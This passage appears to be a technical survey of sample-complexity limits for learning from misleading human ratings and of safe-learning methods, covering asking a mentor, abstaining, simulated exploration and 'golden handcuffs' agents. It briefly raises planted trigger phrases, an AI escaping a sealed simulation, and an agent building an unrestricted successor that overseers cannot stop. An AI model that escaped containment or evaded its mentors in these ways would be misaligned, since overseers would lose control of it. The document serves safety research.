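Let p be the share of interactions with a misleading input. There are two possible worlds, which differ in which of two responses is better on these inputs. Raters choose the first response on misleading inputs with probability ½ + b in one world and ½ − b in the other. On all other inputs, the two responses are equally good and raters choose each with probability ½. (Gaikwad writes α for p and ε for b.) Let γ, the value at stake, be the average loss per interaction if the learner picks the wrong response for the misleading inputs.

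A rating of a misleading input has the same two probabilities in both worlds, but swapped. The KL divergence between the worlds for one such rating is therefore

κ(b) = 2b·ln[(½ + b)/(½ − b)] = 4b·atanh(2b)

If raters split 60–40, then b = 0.1 and κ(b) is 0.0811. Ratings of other inputs add nothing. If inputs arrive at random, n ratings include n·p informative ones on average, so the divergence of the whole record is n·p·κ(b). By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, the learner picks the wrong response in at least one world with probability at least ¼·exp(−n·p·κ(b)). Each wrong pick costs γ, so the expected loss in that world is at least

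(γ/4)·exp(−n·p·κ(b))

To guarantee a loss of at most x·γ, the learner therefore needs

n ≥ ln(1/(4x))/(p·κ(b))

For p = 0.01, b = 0.1 and a target of one twentieth of γ, this comes to 1,985 ratings. Gaikwad's own method uses about 14,979. It relies on the average rating of the misleading inputs, and Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error rate of at most 5% after ln(20)/(2b²) such ratings, which is just under 150. Only one rating in 100 is of a misleading input, so the total is about 100 times larger.

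The true minimum for these two worlds lies in between, at about 6,700. The learner's best strategy is to take a vote among the informative ratings, and the last column of the table gives the resulting loss.

| Ratings | Lower bound on the loss | Smallest achievable loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.1% of γ | 26.5% of γ |
| 1,985 | 5.0% of γ | 18.7% of γ |
| 3,000 | 2.2% of γ | 13.6% of γ |
| 6,700 | 0.1% of γ | 5.0% of γ |
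| 10,000 | 0.008% of γ | 2.2% of γ |

These figures are the same whether the raters favour the better response or the worse one, because a learner who knows that they favour the worse one can choose the response that loses the vote. Learning is hard in the theorem because the ratings are rarely informative and only slightly better than coin flips, not because they mislead the learner.

### How much is at stake

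If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ cannot exceed p. When p = 0.01, for example, mistakes on the rare inputs lower the average reward by at most 0.01. The target of γ/20 is then at most 0.0005 per interaction, and a developer who would accept an average loss of 0.01 needs no ratings. As in passive testing, the bound matters more if the rare inputs are more common in real use than in training. With p = 0.01 in training and p_D = 0.1 in use, γ can be as high as 0.1, and the necessary number of ratings stays the same.

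An earlier version of the paper defines γ by the rewards on the misleading inputs alone and wrongly states that the average loss can be at least γ/5. But at p = 0.01, the largest possible loss in its construction is γ/50. The proof works only if misleading inputs make up more than a fifth of all interactions.

### Where the exponential belongs

The online abstract says that any learner needs exp(n·p·b²) samples, in this section's notation. In the theorem, n is already the number of ratings, and the exponential has a minus sign and describes the loss. It limits how fast the loss can shrink as ratings accumulate. A rapidly shrinking lower bound is good news for the learner, since making the target ten times stricter adds only about 2,840 ratings to the minimum of 1,985. (The smallest achievable loss also shrinks exponentially in the long run, but with an exponent about a quarter as large.)

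The number of ratings needed grows only in proportion to 1/p and, for small b, to 1/b². The abstract in the third version of the paper omits the claim about exponentially many samples, but the abstract on the listing page still includes it.

That third version, dated 15 September 2025 and still the latest in December 2025, describes synthetic tests but has placeholders instead of results, so the paper's claims rest on its proofs.

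### What flags add

According to the abstract, a learner with the oracle needs only on the order of 1/(p·b²) ratings. But the lower bound for a learner without the oracle is of the same order, so the two results don't show that the oracle reduces the number of ratings needed.

The two-point method could not have shown an advantage from the oracle, because its learner is already told which inputs are misleading in each world, and flags do not help it tell which world is real. The minimum of 1,985 ratings therefore also applies to a learner with the oracle. The comparison in the earlier version has a further problem, because its lower bound uses ratings that favour the worse response, while its method for a learner with the oracle assumes that ratings still favour the better one, but too weakly.

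The proof can show an advantage for the oracle only if the set of misleading inputs is hidden from the learner. Suppose each possible input is misleading with probability p and no input comes up twice. There is now a pair of worlds for every possible set. Without flags, the learner cannot tell the informative 1% of ratings from the rest, which are coin flips. Raters favour one response by only 50.1% to 49.9% over all inputs, so a vote takes about 676,000 ratings to reach the target. With perfect flags, it again takes 6,700. The oracle reduces the number of ratings by a factor of 1/p, which is large but not exponential. The factor is 100 here and would be 1,000 for a set ten times rarer.

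Real flags would contain mistakes. The next table keeps p = 0.01, b = 0.1 and the target of γ/20.

| Misleading inputs flagged | Other inputs flagged | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | about 6,700 |
| 90% | 0% | about 7,500 |
| 90% | 5% | about 49,000 |
| No flags | No flags | about 676,000 |

Missing a tenth of the misleading inputs barely raises the number of interactions needed, but false alarms raise it a lot. In the third row, only 15% of flagged inputs are misleading, so most of the votes are coin flips. For imperfect flags, Gaikwad gives a count on the order of ln(1/δ)/(p·τ·b²), where τ is the share of misleading inputs that the flags catch. The formula omits the false-alarm rate, so it gives the same answer for the second and third rows.

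Flags are worth more to a learner that can look at inputs before paying for ratings. It could go through about 100 inputs to find a flagged one, then ask 67 different people to rate it. The lower bound does not cover this, because it assumes that only a share p of the ratings are informative. (A learner that already knows the misleading inputs could do the same without an oracle.)

All of these counts also hold only if one answer is right for the whole misleading set. If the set contains 100 equally common but unrelated situations, the learner needs about 67 ratings of each, or about 670,000 ratings across all inputs, even if it knows exactly which inputs belong to the set.

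### Weak ratings and ratings with no information

So far the ratings have differed slightly between the two worlds. If raters instead choose the flattering answer 60% of the time whether it is harmless or harmful, the ratings have the same distribution in both worlds, and the KL divergence is zero. After any number of ratings, the learner still loses at least γ/2 in the worse world, which is what it would lose by tossing a coin.

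A nearly even vote can come from either kind of problem. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, starts from the Bradley–Terry model, the standard assumption that the log-odds of choosing one answer over another equal the difference in their rewards. Xing replaces this with

log-odds = η + β·Δ

where Δ is the difference in value that a rater would see after full deliberation, β measures how much attention the rater pays to it, and η is a habitual preference, for example for fluent or familiar-looking answers. A 50–50 vote may mean that the answers are equally good (Δ is near zero) or that the difference is large but hard to notice (β is near zero). The standard model treats both as equal quality.

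If β is small but positive, more ratings help. With Δ = 2, β = 1 and no habitual preference, raters choose the better answer 88% of the time, and a majority vote of three is right at least 95% of the time. At β = 0.1 they choose it 55% of the time, and the vote needs about 270 ratings to reach 95%. At β = 0.01 it needs about 27,000. Xing proves that the number of ratings must grow in proportion to 1/(β·Δ)². The information per rating in that proof is κ(b) again, written in terms of log-odds. At β = 0, no test has a worst-case error below one half.

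Habitual preferences cause a problem that more ratings cannot fix. Suppose 45% of raters choose a cautious answer over a fluent one, so the log-odds are −0.2. The cautious answer could be slightly worse (Δ = −0.2, β = 1, η = 0). It could also be much better (Δ = 2) if raters pay little attention (β = 0.1) and habitually choose fluent answers (η = −0.4). Both explanations predict exactly the same votes. Xing proves that, with suitable habitual preferences, any assignment of true values to the answers can explain any set of votes.

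The reward model can also introduce an error when the majority votes are right. Xing gives an example in which answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. About 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C, because the difference between B and C is easier to notice. Every majority is correct, yet the Bradley–Terry model ranks B above A, even with unlimited ratings. It gives each answer a single score, and B's large win over C raises B's score above A's.

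Xing looked for signs of limited attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Giving each model a single score left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained, compared with the 2.5% that sampling noise alone would produce on average. The excess is statistically significant but small. Xing points out that pooling different prompts and raters can produce the same pattern, so it is only weak evidence of limited attention.

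### Why more raters may not help

Adding raters averages out their individual mistakes but not a mistake they share. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, make this precise for a learner that improves over K rounds. In each round, M sources, such as human raters or other AI models, compare its behaviour with that of a fixed reference system. For each source, the probabilities of its choices may differ from those of an ideal rater by at most ω in total over all rounds. For some sources within this limit, every learner has a total regret of at least the order of

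max(√(K/M), ω)

up to logarithmic factors. More sources reduce only the first term. The second arises because the deviations can make two different problems produce identical ratings.

Suppose an ideal rater would prefer the right behaviour 60% of the time, but on 1% of rounds all the sources prefer it only 40% of the time. Each such round adds 0.2 to ω, so a million rounds give ω = 2,000. Ignoring constants, the first term is 1,000 with one source and 100 with 100 sources, so the bound is 2,000 either way. Since ω grows in proportion to K, the average loss per round need not approach zero.

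Shi and colleagues also give a method whose regret is on the order of √(K/M) + ω when the learner knows how its environment responds to its actions. The method gives less weight to rounds where its predictions are uncertain. A learner that treats every rating as accurate can have much higher regret, on the order of the smaller of ω·√K and K. In the example, that is a million, the same order as the regret from being wrong in every round.

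### Getting a different kind of feedback

The theory of partial monitoring studies learners who do not directly see how well they are doing. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) sorts problems with finitely many actions by how the smallest possible worst-case regret grows with the number of rounds, n. Except in trivial problems, where there is no regret, this regret grows like √n, n^(2/3) or n, up to logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, these are about 1,000, 10,000 and a million. Problems in the last group are called "hopeless" because different actions would be best in different worlds, and the learner cannot tell from the feedback which of those worlds it is in. A learner faces such a problem when its ratings have the same distribution in two worlds with different best actions.

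An extra action can change the group a problem belongs to, even if it is never the best action. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) gives the example of a spam filter that can answer "don't know" for a fixed penalty and then receives informative feedback. An assistant's developer could similarly pay an expert to check some answers. In a related statistical result, *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) finds that if true labels contain information that preferences lack, an estimate from preferences alone does not converge to the truth, however many preferences there are.

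Learning from experts may also require few answers. In the two-world problem, one reliable expert answer about a misleading input is enough to identify the true world. When p = 0.01 and experts check randomly chosen interactions, 230 checks are enough to reduce the expected loss to γ/20. Reaching the same loss takes 6,700 ordinary ratings if the ratings tend to differ between the two worlds. If they do not, no number of ratings is enough.

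Flags can also prevent mistakes here that no number of ratings can. Suppose that raters favour the right response in 99% of situations and the wrong one in the other 1%, and that nothing in the ratings shows which situations are which. A learner that always follows the majority will be wrong in 1% of situations, however many ratings it collects. If flags mark exactly those situations, the learner can reverse the majority's choice there and make no mistakes.

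If flags catch 90% of the misleading situations and 5% of the others, reversing every flagged majority would raise the learner's error rate from 1% to about 5%, because it would correct 0.9% of situations and spoil 4.95%. If the learner instead sends the flagged situations to a reliable expert, it is wrong only in the 0.1% that the flags miss, and the expert has to check about 6% of all situations.

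## Learning to act safely when the first mistake is irreversible

A learner that receives misleading ratings can still keep learning after a mistake. Some mistakes make that impossible, such as when an assistant managing a company's servers deletes the only copy of the company's records.

Suppose an assistant has two possible actions when it first encounters a trigger. In world 0 the first action is catastrophic and the second is harmless, and in world 1 the reverse is true. The two worlds are identical before the trigger, so the assistant's record has the same distribution in both, however long it is. The assistant therefore picks the first action with the same probability a in both worlds, and causes a catastrophe with probability a in world 0 and 1 − a in world 1. At least one of these probabilities is ½ or more. Keeping the probability of catastrophe below δ in both worlds, for any δ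 below ½, therefore has infinite sample complexity unless the assistant gets information from outside.

The trigger rate affects only how soon this happens. At p = 0.001, the trigger appears in the next 1,000 interactions with probability 63%, so in at least one of the worlds a catastrophe occurs during those interactions with probability at least 32%. With ten unrelated triggers of this kind, in at least one world the learner avoids catastrophe on all ten with probability at most 1 in 1,024.

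A mistake can also harm one user irreversibly without ending the learning. If the developer hears of it immediately, one harmed user is enough to show which action is right. But if reports take a day and the system handles a million interactions a day, a trigger with probability 0.001 per interaction comes up about 1,000 times before the first report arrives.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. It sorts earlier guarantees by whether they avoid the problem by assuming the learner can recover from every error, giving it knowledge in advance, or letting it ask for help. Some papers make the first assumption implicitly, by defining regret so that the learner is compared with an ideal policy only from its current state onwards. A learner that has entered Hell then counts as optimal,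 because no action there is better than any other.

### Doing nothing

If the assistant can always refuse to act, it can avoid catastrophe by never acting, but then it may be useless. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies this trade-off. In each of T rounds, the learner either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy that works well on familiar inputs. Following the policy gives a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit. The reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

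They prove that caution fails if every input is far from the familiar ones. Let all inputs lie at distance T. In one world acting always earns 1, and in the other it earns 1 − L·T, which is a large loss. Averaged over the two worlds, a learner that never acts has a regret of T/2, and one that acts even once has a regret of at least (L·T − 1)/2. With T = 1,000 and L = 1, these are 500 and 499.5. (The published proof ends with a factor that can be zero, but a weighted average of the two regrets gives the result.)

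If the inputs instead come from a fixed distribution, the learner's average regret per round can approach zero. Liaw and Plaut achieve this by letting the learner act only within a trusted region around familiar inputs, where a mistake does limited harm, and only where the evidence does not already show that acting is harmful. However, the regret bound grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. The guarantee also holds only if abstaining is safe, which it may not be for a car on a motorway or an assistant talking to someone in a crisis.

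### Making the mistakes in a simulation

The forum post *Online Learning 2* describes an idea of Jessica Taylor's in which the learner has an exploration phase where catastrophes do no damage. The catastrophes may be simulated, or human overseers may judge what would have happened without letting it happen. The learner tries K complete policies, called "experts", and then picks one for real use.

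On each input, an expert earns a reward of at most b and incurs a catastrophic risk between 0 and 1. Its payoff is the reward minus risk/t, where t is the risk tolerance. With t = 0.001, one certain catastrophe cancels 1,000 units of reward. The learner must find, with probability at least 1 − δ, an expert whose average payoff is within ε of the best.

A standard method, Median Elimination, uses only the fact that payoffs lie between −1/t and b. It needs on the order of

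K·(b + 1/t)²·ln(1/δ)/ε²

trials. For K = 10, b = 1, t = 0.001, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about three billion, ignoring constants.

The learner needs far fewer trials if catastrophes are all-or-nothing and some expert never causes one, because it can then discard every expert that does. A catastrophe rate of ε·t, or one in 10,000, lowers an expert's average payoff by 0.1. An expert with that rate has a 0.5% chance of getting through about 53,000 trials without a catastrophe, so 530,000 trials are enough to screen all ten experts with 95% confidence. As a comment under the post points out, the number of trials grows like 1/t instead of 1/t².

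This rule may discard the expert with the best payoff if that expert has a tiny risk and a much higher reward. Weighing risk against reward takes on the order of K·b·ln(1/δ)/(t·ε²) trials. That is about three million here, still far below three billion, because the risk of any expert worth considering is close to zero nearly all the time and so varies little.

The post's own proposal removes t from the count altogether. For each expert, the learner needs a guess G at the distribution of inputs on which that expert causes catastrophes. The guess must give every input at least 1/a of its true probability in that distribution, for a known constant a. The learner draws one input x from the distribution of real use, U, and another, x′, from G. It then scores the expert by

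reward(x) − min{a·(b + ε), U(x′)·risk(x′)/(t·G(x′))}

The ratio U/G corrects for oversampling dangerous inputs. The cap keeps the scores within a narrow range and never applies to an expert with an acceptable risk. The number of trials falls to the order of K·(b + a·(b + ε))²·ln(1/δ)/ε².

| Method | t = 0.001 | t = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the range of payoffs | 3 billion | 3,000 trillion |
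| Discard after a catastrophe, ordinary inputs | 530,000 | 530 million |
| Substitute score, a = 10 | 430,000 | 430,000 |
| Discard after a catastrophe, inputs from G, a = 10 | 510 | 510 |

The last row follows from another remark in the comments, that a learner who tolerates no risk can sample from G. If catastrophes are all-or-nothing, each draw from G exposes a dangerous expert with probability at least 1/a, however rarely that expert fails in real use. With a = 10, 51 draws per expert are enough. Comparing the rewards of the remaining experts takes up to about 12,000 more trials. Most of the saving therefore comes from having G to sample from, and the substitute score is useful mainly when the learner must trade a small risk against reward.

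*Online Learning 2* acknowledges that such a guess may be very hard to find, because it has to cover every dangerous input for every expert. If it gives no weight to some trigger, no finite a exists. The learner must also know the distribution of real use, and the simulation must be sealed, because an AI system that escapes can cause a real catastrophe during exploration.

### Asking before acting

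The learner can solve the two-world problem by asking one question of someone who knows the answer, however rare the trigger is. It only has to ask before it acts, so the difficulty is recognising when to ask.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that can ask a mentor in any of T rounds what the mentor would do. The learner never sees how close it came to disaster, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. The aim is for the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds to approach the mentor's as T grows, while the share of rounds in which it asks falls toward zero.

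The paper assumes "local generalisation" to connect one situation with another. If the learner is in situation x and does what the mentor would do in situation x′, the chance of catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′. The first theorem shows that this assumption is not enough. If the learner asks the mentor questions in a vanishing share of rounds, the worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches 1, even though the mentor never causes one.

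In the proof, situations are random numbers between 0 and 1. The proof divides this range into equal sections and flips a coin to decide the right action in each. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle. Take a million rounds, L = 1, 2,000 sections and 1,000 questions. At least 1,000 sections get no question, and guessing there leads to about 250,000 wrong actions. None of them has more than a 1-in-4,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the average is 1 in 8,000. Together, they leave the learner less than one chance in a trillion of avoiding a catastrophe. (A learner that asks in, say, 10% of rounds for ever escapes the theorem, but it never becomes self-sufficient.)

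Requiring the mentor's policy to come from a simple class is also not enough on its own to protect the learner from unrelated rare cases like these sections. Suppose the mentor takes action 1 in one hidden section and action 0 everywhere else, and any other choice is fatal. This policy belongs to a class with VC dimension 2. With about 32,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the learner has only about a 3% chance of asking about the hidden section, but a million rounds will almost certainly include it.

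The two assumptions together do make safe learning possible. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues gives the following method, which improves on the 2024 version:

1. A default learner proposes an action. It learns the mentor's policy from Q questions asked at random times.
2. If the mentor took the same action in some recorded situation within distance r, the learner follows the proposal.
3. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do.

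The number of rounds in which the proposals differ from the mentor's choice is at most on the order of (T/Q)·(d·ln Q + 1/σ), where d is the VC dimension of the class and 1/σ limits how concentrated the situations may be. Following a wrong proposal adds at most L·r to the chance of catastrophe, because the proposed action was right in a nearby situation. With suitable choices of Q and r, the total added risk is at most on the order of L·T^(−1/(2j+2))·(d·ln T + 1/σ), where j is the number of features that describe a situation. The number of questions is then on the order of T^((2j+1)/(2j+2)), times factors for the complexity of the class and the spread of the situations.

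The next table leaves out those other factors and all constants.

| Features j | Questions in a million rounds | Rounds until T^(−1/(2j+2)) falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10¹² |
| 5 | 316,000 | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 534,000 | 10⁴⁴ |

With ten features, the bound allows the learner to ask a question in about half of the first million rounds. A conversation has far more than ten features, so the guarantee gives almost no practical assurance for an assistant. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when there are many features, and suggest starting the learner with existing data.

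Their 2025 paper also covers actions that change which situations come next. In that setting, the learner's total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most on the order of L·T^((2j+1)/(2j+2))·(d·ln T + 1/σ). This measure counts the full loss when the learner enters Hell while the mentor reaches Heaven. Two guarantees from 2019, one by Vanessa Kosoy and one by Odalric-Ambrym Maillard and colleagues, required a finite number of states, and their bounds grew in proportion to that number. Kosoy's learner can eventually outperform its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

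Local generalisation is a strong assumption when triggers are involved. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, a good description of the two cases must place them far apart. A planted trigger phrase creates the same kind of jump, since two prompts that differ in one word may need opposite responses. The learner must then measure distance in a way that reflects a difference it has never seen. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

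### When wrong models of the mentor look right

A learner can instead keep a list of hypotheses about the mentor and ask the mentor when the hypotheses make different predictions. The number of questions then depends on how the wrong hypotheses fail.

Suppose a learner has 1,000 equally likely hypotheses about what its mentor would do and faces 1,000 decisions, and that any action other than the mentor's is catastrophic. On each decision, a different hypothesis predicts one action and the other 999 all predict another. The majority is wrong only on the decision where the true hypothesis is the exception. Each decision on which the learner follows the majority without asking the mentor therefore adds 1/1,000 to its overall chance of catastrophe. To keep that chance to 5%, it can skip asking on at most 50 decisions and must be prepared to ask on the other 950. It will ask about 500 questions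 on average, because it can stop once an answer identifies the true hypothesis.

The number of questions grows like 1/w, where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Up to 1/w hypotheses can have at least that much weight, and each may need its own question. If half of the remaining hypotheses were wrong at each decision, ten questions would be enough, and the number would grow only like ln(1/w).

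Most wrong hypotheses about a person would soon mispredict something ordinary, and many would be ruled out at once. The hardest to rule out match the mentor perfectly until a single chosen moment. There may be a great many of these under a prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its description. If the true hypothesis takes 20 bits more to describe than one of them, about a million of them could have at least as much weight as the true hypothesis.

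### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that hands over control when a situation is new in a way that might matter. The agent considers all computable models of its environment, giving simpler ones more weight, and normally takes the action with the highest expected reward. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its models allow rewards as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, trying something new can therefore improve its expected reward only slightly, but could lower it a great deal according to its models.

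A mentor chooses the next action whenever the agent's expected value drops to −1 or below. If the agent assigns probability h to receiving −L forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)·h. It therefore hands over control whenever h is at least 2/(L + 1), which is about 0.2% for L = 1,000.

The safety proof uses the two-world argument. For any event E that has not yet happened, one of the agent's models matches the true environment until E happens, then gives a reward of −L forever. Nothing that happens before E can count against this model, so its share of the weight stays at least about 2^(−K(E)), where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E. If L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where C is a constant that does not depend on E, the agent's own optimiser never causes E before a mentor has done so. If L is 1,000 times that threshold, the optimiser never causes E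 until mentors have caused it at least 36 times.

The expected number of these safety handovers is at most

(L/(1 − γ))·ln(1/w)

over the agent's whole life, where w is now the prior weight of the true environment and γ, the discount factor, sets how far ahead the agent looks. With γ = 0.99, L = 1,000 and w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, that is about seven million. The dependence on w is only logarithmic, but L has to double for every extra bit in the description of E. Covering all events of up to 20 bits raises the bound to about seven billion, even ignoring C. The guarantee therefore protects against catastrophes with a short description, and much less against a trigger that depends on a long secret key.

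The agent also follows its mentors at random times to learn from them. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that its expected future reward eventually comes close to or exceeds its best mentor's at almost all times, while the share of time it spends following mentors approaches zero. With γ = 0.99 and their schedule, a mentor is in control about 70% of the time around step one million, and the share falls to 10% only after some 50 billion steps.

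No computer can run this agent exactly, because it considers every computable model. It also doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve a goal that its mentors can't, even one that is simple to describe. And it might create a successor without its restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

### What the helper has to provide

The guarantees ask for different things from outside the learner.

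| Approach | Does the helper have to be safe? | When must help be available? | Who has to notice the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining | Doing nothing must be safe | In every round | The learner, by distance from familiar inputs |
| Simulated trials | One expert must never cause a catastrophe | Before release | The overseers or the simulation, which must recognise every catastrophe |
| Asking in unfamiliar situations | The learner is only about as safe as the mentor | In every round, before the learner acts | The learner, by exact distances |
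| Golden handcuffs | Yes, even in situations that the agent created | At every step, sometimes for hundreds in a row | The agent, through its models |

Even a very good mentor may not be safe enough. If a mentor has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, the chance of avoiding one for a million rounds is about 1 in 22,000. A learner that matches this mentor meets the guarantee but will almost certainly cause a catastrophe over that many rounds. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if no nearly safe mentor exists for it.

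People must also be available to answer the questions. If a service with a million interactions a day sent 3% of them to people who can each answer 100 questions a day, it would need 300 people on duty, and every user with a question pending would have to wait.

Neither kind of mentor has to recognise the trigger. Ebtekar and Cohen stress that their mentors need only know a safe action, not identify every catastrophic one. This helps when some action, such as shutting the system down, is safe whatever the trigger is. If no such action exists and the mentor knows no more about the trigger than the learner does, the two-world argument also applies to the mentor, and asking does not reduce the risk.
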